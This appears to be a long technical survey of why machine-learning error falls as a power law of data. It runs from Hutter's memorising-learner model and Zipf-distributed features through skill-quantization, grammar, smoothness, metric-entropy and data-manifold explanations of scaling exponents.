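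Word frequencies are also a borderline case for the theory. In ordinary text a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, which means α ≈ 0. The formula then gives β = 0, or no learning. The terms 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on also do not have a finite sum, so the vocabulary must be finite, and its size affects the curve. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the error is about 0.65 after 100 examples, 0.41 after 1,000 and 0.18 after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in data reduces the error by about 0.23. On logarithmic axes the local exponent rises from 0.2 to 0.35, so no single exponent describes the curve.

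### Noisy labels

Real labels are seldom certain. The same phrase in a text can be followed by different words, and two people may label the same photograph differently. In Hutter's extension, feature i has label 1 with some probability instead of having a fixed label. The learner estimates that probability by the share of 1s among the labels it has seen for the feature, and uses the estimate as its prediction. If it has seen the feature nᵢ times, the excess squared error on that feature is r(1 − r)/nᵢ, where r is the probability that the label differs from its usual value. On a new feature, the error is still 1.

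Averaging over the possible values of nᵢ leads to an awkward function. Hutter replaces 1/nᵢ with 1/(nᵢ + 1), which is correct to within a factor of two, and finds

excess error ≈ [1 − r(1 − r)]·E(n) + r(1 − r)·Ē(n + 1),

where E is the noise-free curve and Ē is its running average. He calls it remarkable that a running average turns up in the error on a single next example. Counting parameters explains it. As with a bag of coins of different biases, every feature seen so far adds the same amount to the error, here r(1 − r)/n, however common it is. The total is r(1 − r)/n times the number of different features seen so far, and that number divided by n is the running average. This is the familiar law for a model with d parameters, except that here d grows with the sample.

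With ten equally likely features and 10% noise, the excess error after 1,000 examples is about 0.0009 and falls as 1/n. Without noise it would be practically zero. Noise turns the exponential curve of a finite model into the usual power law, but it affects Zipf data much less. With α = 1, the same noise raises the excess error after 10,000 examples from 0.0089 to about 0.0097. The exponent does not change, because E and Ē both fall as n^(−β).

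Under absolute loss, the estimation error of each feature falls as the inverse square root of the number of times it has been seen. The errors on features already seen then add up to a term in n^(−1/2). If α is above 1, β is above 1/2, so this term falls more slowly than the n^(−β) error from new features and dominates for large n. If α is below 1, the n^(−β) term dominates as before.

Hutter concludes that the loss should in general be a sum of three terms, at least conceptually:

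- the irreducible error, which comes from the noise itself;
- an estimation term, which falls as n^(−1/2) under absolute loss and as n^(−1) under locally quadratic losses;
- the n^(−β) term of the noise-free model.

When β is as small as it is in most language models, the last term outweighs the estimation term except at the smallest sample sizes. The exponent then no longer depends on the loss function, and Hutter suggests that this may be another regularity of large models.

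### When the rare features are missing

Later researchers have used the model to ask what happens when the training data lack some of the rare cases. Dohmatob and colleagues apply it to text and other data that AI systems generate. Such systems tend to leave out the unlikely outputs, partly because their users set them to, and partly because a system that trained on a finite sample has never met the rarest cases. Suppose that the training data contain only the k commonest features, while the test data contain them all. The error then behaves like

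n^(−α/(1+α)) + k^(−α),

apart from constant factors. With α = 1/2 and k = 1,000, it levels off around 0.03 once n reaches roughly k^(1+α), or 32,000 examples. More data from the same source bring no further improvement. If even a small share of the examples comes from the original source, the plateau ends eventually. The wait is inversely proportional to that share, so at 1% it lasts about a hundred times longer, until some 3 million examples.

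Dohmatob and colleagues tested the idea on a transformer that learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. When they trained it on answers generated by an earlier model, its error levelled off as the theory predicts. On a learning curve, this plateau looks like irreducible error, but it isn't evidence of noise in the task. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) also uses Hutter's model, but replaces n with the number of independent examples, since a memorising learner gains nothing from a second copy.

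### Nothing generalises

Hutter describes the model as "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", but he believes it captures a true reason for the power laws. He leaves open whether the relation β = α/(1+α) holds outside the model, which also doesn't cover network size. Its most serious gap is that the learner never generalises. Knowing the label of "dog" doesn't help it with "dogs". A neural network that behaved like this would treat every new photograph as a new feature, because no two are exactly alike, and its error would stay at 100%.

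To handle unseen inputs, the learner can group similar inputs into cells and memorise a label for each cell. If the cells are fixed in advance, the theory applies almost unchanged, usually with noisy labels. Hutter thinks a good grouping more plausibly depends on the data and becomes finer as the sample grows, which would change the exponent. He suggests that nearest-neighbour methods might be a manageable next step, and he lists continuous features as an open problem because he knew of no tractable model of them with interesting learning curves. Novikov acknowledges the same gap in his version, where a learner has either mastered a situation or not, and mastering one situation never helps with another.

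Rohin Shah, then a researcher at DeepMind like Hutter, discussed the model in 2021 in his Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. He was more convinced by a rival explanation from Yasaman Bahri and colleagues, in which data lie near a low-dimensional surface and a larger sample covers that surface more finely. He suspected that a lookup table was too crude to capture the facts about neural networks that matter for scaling, and he preferred to assume a low-dimensional surface rather than a particular distribution such as Zipf's.

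A commenter objected that Hutter's model deserved more credit for its simplicity, because it yields power laws without any generalisation, and said that it needed to be refuted. Shah parodied this argument by saying that modelling cows as spheres of constant density, heavier than air, explains why they don't float away, but the simplicity of the explanation is no reason to believe that cows are spheres. He added that Hutter's model, taken literally, is easy to refute, since neural networks often give the right answer on inputs they have never seen.

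The commenter then proposed applying the model to neural networks by assuming that a network is right on any input close enough to a training example. Shah pointed out that with enough data this is a nearest-neighbour method, and that by the rival theory's argument the dimension of the data would then determine the exponent. He could not see how to carry the Zipf assumption over. In Hutter's model the labels of two almost identical inputs are unrelated, so a nearby training example does not help predict a label. For the model to apply to a neural network, the features would have to be units that recur across many different inputs, and Hutter does not say what those units might be.

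## Rare cases beyond Hutter's model

Hutter left open whether β = α/(1+α) is an artefact of a learner that only memorises. That learner's error is the probability that the next item is new, which statisticians studied long before machine learning existed. Their work answers part of Hutter's question. It is harder to determine whether a learner that generalises can follow the same rule.

### Unseen species

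Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated the probability of a new item by dividing the number of items that occur exactly once in the sample by the sample size. An item with probability θ occurs exactly once in n + 1 draws with probability (n + 1)·θ(1 − θ)^n. Summing over all items and dividing by n + 1 gives Hutter's formula for E(n). For Zipf data with α = 1, a sample of 10,000 contains about 177 different items, and about 89 of them occur once. The estimate is therefore 0.0089, which matches the error on the learning curve. This method requires no labels or test data.

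Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007), in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*, survey the general theory, in which balls fall at random into infinitely many boxes. The boxes can stand for species, distinct entries in a database column, or words an author knows. Samuel Karlin wrote the first systematic study in the 1960s. Let K(n) be the expected number of different items after n draws. Each draw raises K by the probability that the draw is new, so the learning curve E(n) = K(n + 1) − K(n) is the slope of K. Karlin proved that, whatever the probabilities, the ratio of the actual number of different items in one long sample to K(n) approaches 1. For an infinite list of items, K(n) grows without limit but more slowly than n, and its growth can otherwise be almost arbitrary.

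A power law appears when the rare items are numerous enough. Suppose that about C·x^(−ρ) items have a probability above x, where ρ lies between 0 and 1. After n examples the learner has met most items with a probability above 1/n, and there are about C·n^ρ of those. The full calculation changes only the constant:

K(n) ≈ C·Γ(1 − ρ)·n^ρ and E(n) ≈ ρ·K(n)/n.

When K grows as a power of n, it follows Heaps' law, which Harold Heaps described for the vocabulary of documents. The error then falls as n^(−(1−ρ)). If a text of a million words contains 50,000 different ones and ρ is 0.6, the next word has about a 3% chance of being new.

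In Hutter's Zipf distribution, the probability α·i^(−(α+1)) exceeds x for all ranks i below (α/x)^(1/(1+α)), so ρ = 1/(1+α) and his exponent is 1 − ρ = α/(1+α). The data need not follow a Zipf distribution exactly. For any learner that errs only on first encounters, the error stays between two constant multiples of n^(−(1−ρ)) if the number of items with probability above x stays between two constant multiples of x^(−ρ).

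### The Pitman–Yor process

The Pitman–Yor process, also called the two-parameter Poisson–Dirichlet process, produces a heavy tail without anyone fixing the probabilities in advance. Statisticians explain it with a restaurant in which each table stands for an item. When n customers sit at K tables, the next customer opens a new table with probability

(c + δK)/(n + c),

and otherwise joins an existing table, usually a crowded one. The concentration c is a positive number, and the discount δ is at least 0 and less than 1.

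Hutter's 2021 claim that this process leads only to β = 1 is true for δ = 0, where the chance of a new item is c/(n + c), but wrong for every larger δ. Once K is large, the chance of a new item is about δK/n. K therefore grows in proportion to n^δ, so the chance of a new item falls as n^(−(1−δ)) and β = 1 − δ. With c = 1 and δ = 0.5, the expected chance is 11% after 100 examples and 1.1% after 10,000, compared with 1% and 0.01% for δ = 0.

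The work he cites for the remark supports the correction. Buntine and Hutter (2010), in *A Bayesian View of the Poisson-Dirichlet Process*, give the same formula for the chance of a new item and show that the k-th largest probability falls roughly as k^(−1/δ) when δ is positive, and geometrically when δ is zero. A Zipf tail with 1 + α = 1/δ has α/(1+α) = 1 − δ, so both results give the same exponent. *Conditional formulae for Gibbs-type exchangeable random partitions* (2013) likewise presents δ as a way to model the growth of K more effectively.

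The process also partly provides the continuous features that Hutter's model lacks, since its items can be points from a continuous distribution and β can take any value above 0 and up to 1. But each point recurs exactly, and its label doesn't help predict the label of a neighbouring point.

### Skills instead of inputs

Rohin Shah objected to the lookup table because neural networks often give the right answer on inputs they have never seen. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, avoid the objection by counting skills rather than inputs. They conjecture that predicting text takes very many separate skills, or "quanta", such as recalling a fact or adding two numbers. In their model, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most used skills first. The k-th most used skill is useful on a share of the examples proportional to k^(−(α+1)).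 Addition is one skill that covers any number of sums, so a network can generalise and still have a tail of rare skills left to learn.

If each missing skill adds the same loss on the examples that need it, a network with the first k skills has an excess loss proportional to k^(−α). If learning a skill takes τ examples of its use, the argument for Hutter's Zipf features holds with n/τ in place of n. The number of skills learned is then proportional to (n/τ)^(1/(1+α)), and the data exponent is again α/(1+α). With a larger τ, the network needs proportionally more data to reach the same error, and the curve varies less from run to run. If missing a rare skill adds more loss than missing a common one, the excess loss gains a logarithmic factor. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the idea to repeated text, assuming that further passes over the same text create no new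 rare skills.

Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. Each input consists of 100 random bits and a marker for the subtask, and the network must predict whether the sum of three bits specific to that subtask is odd or even. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

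The exponents fit less well. In one-pass training, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. The networks learned rare subtasks faster than the theory assumes, with learning time growing as the −0.81 power of frequency instead of the −1 power, but that alone would raise the prediction only to 0.35. The finite number of subtasks probably explains some of the rest, because a curve over 500 subtasks must eventually fall faster than a power law. With repeated passes over a fixed sample, the exponent was also higher than predicted when α was small. Michaud and colleagues suspect that they stopped training too early for some subtasks. When they included subtasks learned after the stopping point, the number learned grew roughly as n^(1/(1+α)).

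The order of learning may matter too. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. In its alternative, the "domino" model, the network learns skills one after another, each in about the same time. The number of skills learned then grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the exponent is α rather than α/(1+α). In one-pass training this would also be the data exponent, and for the parity task it would be 0.4. The paper doesn't claim that the domino model fully describes scaling. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews other accounts, including evidence that language models learn component tasks before the composite tasks that build on them. If skills depend on one another like this, their frequency alone doesn't determine the order in which they are learned.

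### Finding the skills of a language model

Unlike the parity task, language has no ready-made list of skills, so Michaud and colleagues tried to recover one from the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. They chose 10,000 tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently. For each token they computed the gradient, the direction in which training on that token would push the parameters, and then grouped tokens with similar gradients. They reasoned that similar gradients suggest the model uses the same internal mechanisms. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers.

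The loss of the Pythia models fell with model size at an exponent of 0.083, which in this theory equals α. The slope of group size against rank on logarithmic axes should therefore be −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, and Michaud and colleagues put its uncertainty at 0.2 or more. This constrains the data exponent only loosely, since an uncertainty of 0.2 allows slopes from −1.04 to −1.44, which correspond to data exponents from 0.04 to 0.31.

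They also tried the method on the parity task, where the correct slope was −1.4, and got about −1.1. The target of −1.08 is uncertain too, because their fit had no floor. The fit by Barkeshli and colleagues, which has one, would put the target near −1.15. The sample contains only tokens that a small model already predicts well, so it provides little evidence about the rare skills that set the exponent.

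The loss on individual tokens is also ambiguous evidence. On some tokens, it drops suddenly at a particular model size, as expected if the prediction needs a single skill. On most, it improves at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret this as many skills contributing to one prediction, but they admit that smooth learning without discrete skills might be the simpler explanation. They say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption.

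Published scaling exponents offer another check, since the data exponent β should equal the model-size exponent divided by one plus that exponent. For DeepMind's language runs, this predicts a β of 0.25 to 0.26. The original fit gave 0.285, which is fairly close, but the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gave 0.366, which is much closer to the model-size exponent itself. Even before the refit, Michaud and colleagues judged the evidence too messy to support or contradict their model.

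### Rules of a grammar

*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) studies data in which the recurring units are known but there are too many possible inputs to memorise. A grammar replaces a class label with s symbols, then replaces each of those with s symbols, and so on for L layers, picking one of m rules for each replacement. The network receives only the bottom row of symbols. The number of possible rows grows exponentially with their length, but all of them are built from the same set of rules.

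One task is to name the label at the top. A network can learn a rule once the correlation between the label and the symbols that the rule produces exceeds the sampling noise. For a rule with probability f, the correlation is proportional to f and the noise to √(f/n), so the number of examples needed is proportional to 1/f. This is the threshold of the quantization model, and for this grammar it equals τ = v·m^(L−1), where v is the number of symbols available at each layer. With v = 25 symbols and m = 25 rules per symbol, τ is 625 for L = 2 layers and about 390,000 for L = 4.

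If all the rules are equally common, the network learns them all at about the same sample size, so the error stays high and then drops suddenly. If the rules of one layer follow a Zipf distribution, the error falls as n^(−α/(1+α)) after an early phase that depends on τ. Convolutional networks followed the predicted curves for several values of α. This is the best evidence that the rule extends beyond memorisation, though it comes from data that Cagnetta and colleagues designed to have such units.

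The exponent changes if the task is to predict the last symbol of the row from the symbols before it. The network now improves by using more context, and for that it must reconstruct a larger part of the tree. Reconstructing ℓ layers takes a number of examples proportional to m^(2ℓ), and each further layer multiplies the excess loss by about m/v^(s−1). Eliminating ℓ gives

β = ln(v^(s−1)/m) / (2 ln m),

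which doesn't contain α. For s = 2, v = 32 and m = 8, β is 1/3. Transformers trained on such grammars approached the same slope whether the rules were equally common, followed a Zipf distribution, or had all their probability on a single rule. The distribution of rules changed the floor and the local shape of the curve. It sets the exponent only in the first stage, when the network memorises the shortest contexts. On a grammar with one layer, the excess loss does fall as n^(−α/(1+α)).

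Language models train on next-token prediction, so their exponent may have little to do with how often words occur. But the grammars are much simpler than natural language. Every tree has the same shape, only one layer has Zipf-distributed rules, and the choice of a rule never depends on context.

### Where a heavy tail might come from

All of these theories assume the tail, while *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) tries to derive it. In its model, the possible inputs form a grid with many dimensions, and random links join neighbouring points that call for the same behaviour. Linked points form clusters, and each cluster acts as one skill. Percolation theory, a branch of physics that studies such random clusters, describes their sizes. With few links all the clusters are small, and above a critical density of links one giant cluster dominates. At the critical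 density, in six or more dimensions, the share of points in clusters of at least s points falls as s^(−1/2).

Brill takes a cluster's rank to be proportional to this share, so the k-th largest cluster has a size proportional to k^(−2). This gives α = 1 and β = 1/2. The published exponents for DeepMind's language models are lower, so he suggests that language models could learn somewhat more efficiently from data.

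The step from shares to ranks is doubtful. A cluster's rank is the number of clusters larger than it, and in percolation theory that number falls as s^(−3/2), not s^(−1/2). The sizes would then fall only as k^(−2/3), so α would not be positive. The simulations have α = 1 only because Brill grew each cluster from a random starting point, which favours large clusters.

The learner must also fit a function within each cluster, which adds a second power law whose exponent depends on the cluster's dimension. For large samples, the power law with the smaller exponent dominates the error. Both exponents are 1/2 for the nearest-neighbour method in the simulations, so we cannot use the good match between theory and simulation to separate the effect of rare clusters from that of dimension. Above the critical density, the exponent depends only on the giant cluster's dimension.

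### What a curve reveals about the learner

The derivation of β = α/(1+α) that Novikov cites, for people who debug, assemble and repair things, is from 2026, and the model of experience behind it is from 2021, the year of Hutter's paper. These dates don't support his account of the formula as an earlier result that deep learning theory rediscovered. Karlin's work on infinitely many boxes is much older than both the derivation and the model.

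Novikov concludes that a learning curve's shape mainly reflects the learner's environment and only secondarily the learner. In support of this, a lookup table, a list of skills and a convolutional network all have the same exponent, so a learning curve can't be used to identify which of them produced it. But the learner still has an effect, since the parity networks had an exponent of 0.45 where the frequencies alone imply 0.29. The task matters too, since the same kind of grammar gives one exponent for classification and another for next-token prediction.

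The trainer can also change the exponent by choosing the examples. Novikov works out which training frequencies give a memorising learner the lowest error when the frequencies in later use are fixed. It is best to leave out the rarest situations when there are few examples, and to show all situations about equally often when there are many. On Hutter's Zipf data with α = 0.5, dividing 10,000 examples equally among the 1,700 most common features would cut the error from 0.052 to about 0.027, and dividing a million equally among the 120,000 most common would cut it from 0.011 to about 0.003. The exponent rises from 1/3 to nearly 1/2 because most of the examples no longer go to features that the learner already knows.

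A curve can still rule out some explanations. If the error fell faster than 1/n at all sample sizes, the learner could not be erring only the first time it meets each item in an infinite list. But it is more informative to change the frequency of the rare cases and measure the exponent again, as Cagnetta and colleagues did. The exponent changed with α in classification, as it should if rare rules limit how fast the error falls, but not in next-token prediction, where the limit was the depth of the hierarchy.

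## Smoothness, dimension and the size of the function class

In many problems, similar inputs have similar outputs. The price of a 70-square-metre flat, for example, is a good guide to the price of a 71-square-metre one. A learner can therefore use each example to predict the outputs of nearby inputs, which it could not do by memorising alone. The error then depends on how far away the nearby examples are and how much the output can change over that distance. From here on, d is the number of input variables, such as floor area or distance to the nearest station, and K is the number of parameters in a finite-dimensional model, whose excess log loss is then K/(2n).

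### Averaging within cells

Suppose each output is f(x) plus noise of variance σ², where x consists of d numbers between 0 and 1. The learner knows only that f is smooth. Smoothness s = 1 means that, between any two inputs, f changes by at most a constant times the distance between them. For s = 2 the same bound holds for the slopes of f, and for larger whole numbers it holds for the derivatives of order s − 1. *Estimation of a function of low local dimensionality by deep neural networks* (2019) gives the general definition, which also covers fractional s. For s = 1.5, for example, the slopes change by at most a constant times the square root of the distance.

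A simple method cuts the range of each input into intervals of width h, which divides the input space into h^(−d) cells. The prediction for a new input is the average output of the examples in its cell. For s = 1, f varies by an amount of order h inside a cell, which adds a squared error of order h². Each cell holds about nh^d examples, so the noise in its average adds σ²/(nh^d). Apart from constant factors, the excess error is

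h² + σ²/(nh^d).

Narrower cells reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is smallest when the two are about equal, which happens at a width of order n^(−1/(2+d)) and gives an excess error of order n^(−2/(2+d)). With one input, 1,000 examples and noise of variance 1, the best choice is about ten cells of 100 examples each, and each term is about 0.01. With a million examples, the best choice is about 100 cells of 10,000 examples each, and each term is about 0.0001.

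If f is smoother, the learner can fit a polynomial in each cell instead of a constant. The polynomial misses f by an amount of order h^s, so the first term becomes h^(2s), and the same balance gives

excess squared error ≈ n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that this is the best possible rate for smoothness s. Stone's result is for the typical distance between the estimate and f, which falls as n^(−s/(2s+d)). Squaring it gives the rate above. Derivatives of f are harder to learn than f itself, and for a derivative of order m the distance falls as n^(−(s−m)/(2s+d)).

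The number of inputs has a drastic effect. For s = 1:

| Inputs d | β with noise | Data needed to halve the excess error | β without noise | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.8 times | 2 | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 0.17 | 64 times | 0.2 | 32 times |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2 × 10^15 times | 0.02 | 10^15 times |

With ten inputs and a million examples, the learner can split each input into only about three intervals, which already makes 100,000 cells with ten examples each. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression* (2022) notes that the rate does not tend to zero if d grows in proportion to the natural logarithm of n, which is only 28 for a trillion examples.

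Greater smoothness increases β. With ten inputs, β is 0.17 for s = 1, 0.5 for s = 5 and 0.95 for s = 100. Fitting one average per cell adds the usual Kσ²/n to the error for K cells. As in Hutter's model with noisy labels, K grows with the sample, here as n^(d/(2s+d)), so β = 1 − d/(2s+d). K grows more slowly for smoother functions, which brings β closer to 1.

Very smooth functions are still harder to learn in practice than the exponent suggests. With ten inputs, a learner that exploits s = 10 must fit a polynomial of degree 9 in each cell, which has 92,378 coefficients. *Phase transitions in nonparametric regressions* (2021) shows that the classical rate can understate the error at moderate sample sizes. At these sizes, the best degree of smoothness to exploit depends on n and d, and may be lower than the true smoothness of f.

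### Why no method does better

The lower bound comes from a family of functions that no learner can reliably tell apart. Divide the input space into cells of width h again and put a bump in each, pointing up or down at random. A bump of width h can have height of order h^s and still have smoothness s. Each cell contains about nh^d examples, and their average has noise of order σ/√(nh^d). If h^s is no larger than this noise, the learner will often guess a bump's direction wrongly, and each wrong guess gives a squared error of order h^(2s) in that cell. The widest bumps for which this happens have the same width as the cells of the best averaging method, so the lower bound has the same order as that method's error.

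As in worst-case classification, which functions are difficult to estimate depends on the sample size, because with a larger sample only narrower bumps remain undetectable. A particular function can be much easier to estimate. A constant function, for example, has every degree of smoothness, and a learner who correctly guesses that it is constant needs to estimate only one number.

Without noise, the learner doesn't need to average and can copy the output of the nearest example. With n examples spread over d dimensions, that example is typically at a distance of order n^(−1/d). For s = 1 the squared error is therefore of order n^(−2/d), and for general s a suitable interpolation gives

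error ≈ n^(−2s/d).

This rate is also the best possible. If we cut the space into 2n cells, at least half of them contain no example, and adding a bump of height n^(−s/d) to the function in an empty cell doesn't change the data. Removing the noise helps a great deal when there are few input variables, and β can then exceed 1, but it makes little difference with 100, since most of the error comes from the distance to the nearest example.

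### Structure that removes the dimension

Getting a faster rate than the worst case requires stronger assumptions about f. In 1985 Stone studied additive functions, which are sums of d functions of one input each. Their rate is n^(−2s/(2s+1)) for any fixed d, so with 100 inputs and s = 1 the error falls as n^(−0.67) instead of n^(−0.02). *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* (2025) lists other assumptions with similar benefits, including single-index models, in which f depends only on one weighted sum of the inputs.

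Neural networks can exploit some of these structures. *On the rate of convergence of fully connected very deep neural network* (2019) describes a result for functions made up of pieces that each involve only d* of the inputs. For s ≤ 1, suitable networks reach the rate n^(−2s/(2s+d*)) up to logarithmic factors, so the total number of inputs no longer affects the exponent. *Deep Quantile Regression* (2021) argues that smoothness is the wrong measure of complexity when there are many inputs, and recommends studying functions that are compositions of simpler ones. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that dimension is rarely the fundamental obstacle if the problem has a simple structure. The exponent alone therefore does not show how many inputs the data have.

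### Counting the functions in a class

Smoothness and dimension affect how fast prediction error falls only through the size of the function class. The class contains infinitely many functions, so its size is measured at a precision ε. The metric entropy V(ε) is the logarithm of the length of the shortest list of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of one on the list.

For example, a function of one input whose slope is never steeper than 1 can be described to a precision of roughly 0.1 by its starting value and a record, at each of ten points, of whether it has gone up a step, gone down a step or stayed level. This gives 3^10 sequences for each starting value, and a precision of 0.01 gives 3^100. The logarithm of the count, called the metric entropy, grows as 1/ε, where ε is the precision. With d inputs there are (1/ε)^d points, and for smoothness s the metric entropy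 is of order ε^(−d/s).

Yang and Barron (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Determination of Minimax Rates of Convergence*, show that for large classes the metric entropy alone determines the best worst-case rate. The excess error is of order ε², where ε solves

ε² = V(ε)/n.

With V(ε) = ε^(−d/s), the solution is Stone's rate, n^(−2s/(2s+d)). The result holds for squared error with normal noise, and for log loss when the learner is estimating a probability distribution whose probabilities are bounded away from zero.

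The proof that a learner can reach this rate uses a list of functions with precision ε. The learner gives each function on the list the same initial weight, predicts the examples one at a time, and shifts weight towards the functions that predict well. Its total loss is at most V(ε) more than that of the best function on the list, which in turn loses at most about ε² more per example than the true function. The average excess loss is therefore at most V(ε)/n + ε². Making the list finer increases the first term and decreases the second, and the two are equal at the solution above. Averaging the n predictors gives a single predictor with an expected excess loss of at most 2ε².

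For the lower bound, Yang and Barron choose many functions that are clearly different from one another. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, implies that a learner can reliably identify the right one only if the sample carries about as much information as the logarithm of the number of functions. The first half of the proof limits this information to 2nε², so if the logarithm is a little more than twice that, every learner picks the wrong function at least half the time. The argument doesn't use bumps, so it also works for classes where nobody has found a suitable set of difficult functions.

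Smoothness isn't essential for a fast rate. Increasing functions on an interval may have jumps, but their metric entropy is of order 1/ε, the same as for s = 1 and d = 1, so β = 2/3. Another of Yang and Barron's examples is the class of weighted sums of sigmoid units, the soft steps of early neural networks, with a limit on the total size of the weights. Apart from logarithmic factors, β is between 0.52 and 0.57 for ten inputs and about 0.5 for 100. Assuming only smoothness s = 1 would give 0.17 and 0.02. The proof uses an impractically long list of functions, so it doesn't show that a network trained by gradient descent learns this fast.

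For a model with K parameters, V(ε) is about K·log(1/ε), and the equation gives an error of order (K log n)/n, which is too large by a factor of log n. Counting only the functions close to the true one removes this factor, so the error again falls as 1/n.

### Predictive information

The learner's list of functions is used only for the proof, but the same quantity also describes the data themselves. In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby define the predictive information I(n) as how much knowing n past observations reduces the entropy, or uncertainty, of all future ones.

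Let S(n) be the entropy of n observations in a row. Most of it grows in proportion to n, because each observation contains some fresh randomness, S₀, that no amount of past data could predict. The rest is the predictive information, so S(n) = S₀·n + I(n). An ideal predictor's expected log loss on the next observation is S(n + 1) − S(n). Subtracting the irreducible part S₀ leaves

E(n) = I(n + 1) − I(n).

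Under log loss, the ideal predictor's learning curve is the slope of the predictive information I(n). Equivalently, I(n) is the total excess log loss over the first n observations.

Bialek and colleagues illustrate the possible behaviours with three artificial sequences of a billion binary digits each, generated by a model of interacting magnets. In the first, a fixed coupling linked neighbouring digits. In the second, its strength changed at random every 400,000 digits. The third also had couplings between distant digits, which were weaker the further apart the digits were. For all three, the entropy of strings of n digits looked like a straight line when plotted against n. Subtracting that line left a remainder that was constant for the first sequence, logarithmic in n for the second and a power of n for the third.

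If the remainder is constant, there is nothing left to learn after a while, as with a periodic sequence whose phase is known, and the excess error falls faster than 1/n. If the data come from a model with K unknown parameters, I(n) is (K/2)·log n, the total excess error accumulated while learning them. For a coin with unknown bias, this is about 10 bits after a million tosses. If I(n) grows as n^ν with ν between 0 and 1, the excess error falls as n^(−(1−ν)), so β = 1 − ν.

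How fast prediction error falls depends on how many candidate models lie close to the truth. In singular learning theory, the share of models whose excess log loss is below D shrinks as a power of D. Bialek and colleagues suppose that in an infinite-dimensional class it shrinks much faster, as e^(−B/D^μ). Singling out a model that close takes B/D^μ nats in total, and its remaining error adds nD nats over n examples. The sum is smallest at D of order n^(−1/(μ+1)), so error falls as n^(−β) with β = 1/(μ+1). For functions of smoothness s in d dimensions, metric entropy suggests μ = d/(2s), which gives Stone's exponent, 2s/(2s+d).

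They calculate only one case in full, a probability density over a single continuous variable. Their only assumption is a penalty on steep slopes in the density's logarithm, and they find that I(n) grows as √n, reaching about 720 bits after a million examples if the scale of smoothness equals the variable's range. This is equivalent to sorting the data into about √n bins. It gives β = 1/2, as Stone's formula does for s = 1/2, and typical functions under this penalty are that rough. They expect I(n) to grow as a smaller power of n for smoother functions and as a larger power in higher dimensions, but do not calculate those cases.

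Predictive information makes Hutter's conjecture about unbounded complexity more precise. If an ideal predictor's excess log loss falls as n^(−β) forever with β below 1, the data's predictive information grows faster than any multiple of log n, so no finite-dimensional model can account for that growth. Bialek and colleagues saw hints that language behaves this way. However, they derive the learning curve for an ideal predictor. A neural network may learn more slowly, so its total excess loss gives only an upper limit on the predictive information.

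### Data near a surface

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If a classifier relied only on smoothness s = 2 in that many dimensions, β would be about 0.001, but measured exponents for images are hundreds of times larger. One explanation is that real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Photographs of a single chair, for example, might differ only in camera angle, distance and lighting, and would then lie near a surface with a handful of dimensions, called a manifold. If networks learn functions on such a surface, the d in the rate should be the surface's dimension rather than 3,072.

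*Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2022) developed this idea for the number of parameters, P, with unlimited data. It supposes that a larger network cuts the surface into smaller regions. If the network is constant within each of P regions, each region has a width of order P^(−1/d) and the squared error is of order P^(−2/d). If the network instead fits a linear function in each region, as networks built from piecewise-linear units can, the error is of order the width squared, so the squared error is of order P^(−4/d). The paper predicts the exponent 4/d for both squared error and log loss. The exponent is proportional to 1/d because halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many parameters.

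Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the theory to sample size and distinguished two regimes. In the resolution-limited regime, the network has many more parameters than examples and fits every example exactly. The error on a new input then depends on its distance to the nearest example on the surface, which is of order n^(−1/d). They prove only an upper bound of order n^(−1/d) on the loss, but argue that under stronger smoothness assumptions the typical loss falls as n^(−2/d), or as n^(−4/d) if the network is accurate to first order between examples. These are the noise-free rates for s = 1 and s = 2.

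In the variance-limited regime, the sample is much larger than the network, and the training loss differs from the expected loss only by sampling noise with variance proportional to 1/n. If training responds smoothly to this noise, the gap between the test loss and the best loss this network can reach shrinks in proportion to 1/n, whatever the data or the architecture. This is the finite-dimensional law, derived without assuming that training finds the exact minimum. Bahri and colleagues do not prove it for training on small batches, although they expect it to hold.

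### Tests in artificial and real data

To study the variance-limited regime, Bahri and colleagues trained networks with about 1,000 parameters on much larger samples, using every example at each step. They found exponents very close to 1 for every architecture, data set and loss they tried. This is the clearest evidence that real networks follow the finite-dimensional law when they have enough data. The language-model runs with up to 640 tokens per parameter had much smaller fitted exponents, possibly because they made only one pass over the text.

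"Explaining Neural Scaling Laws" tested the resolution-limited regime by using a random "teacher" network to label artificial inputs and training a larger "student" network on the labels. The inputs were spread evenly over a cube with two to nine dimensions, so their dimension d was known exactly. The students' error exponents closely followed 4/d, which falls from 2 at d = 2 to 0.44 at d = 9. These data meet the theory's assumptions of a smooth target, no noise and evenly spread inputs.

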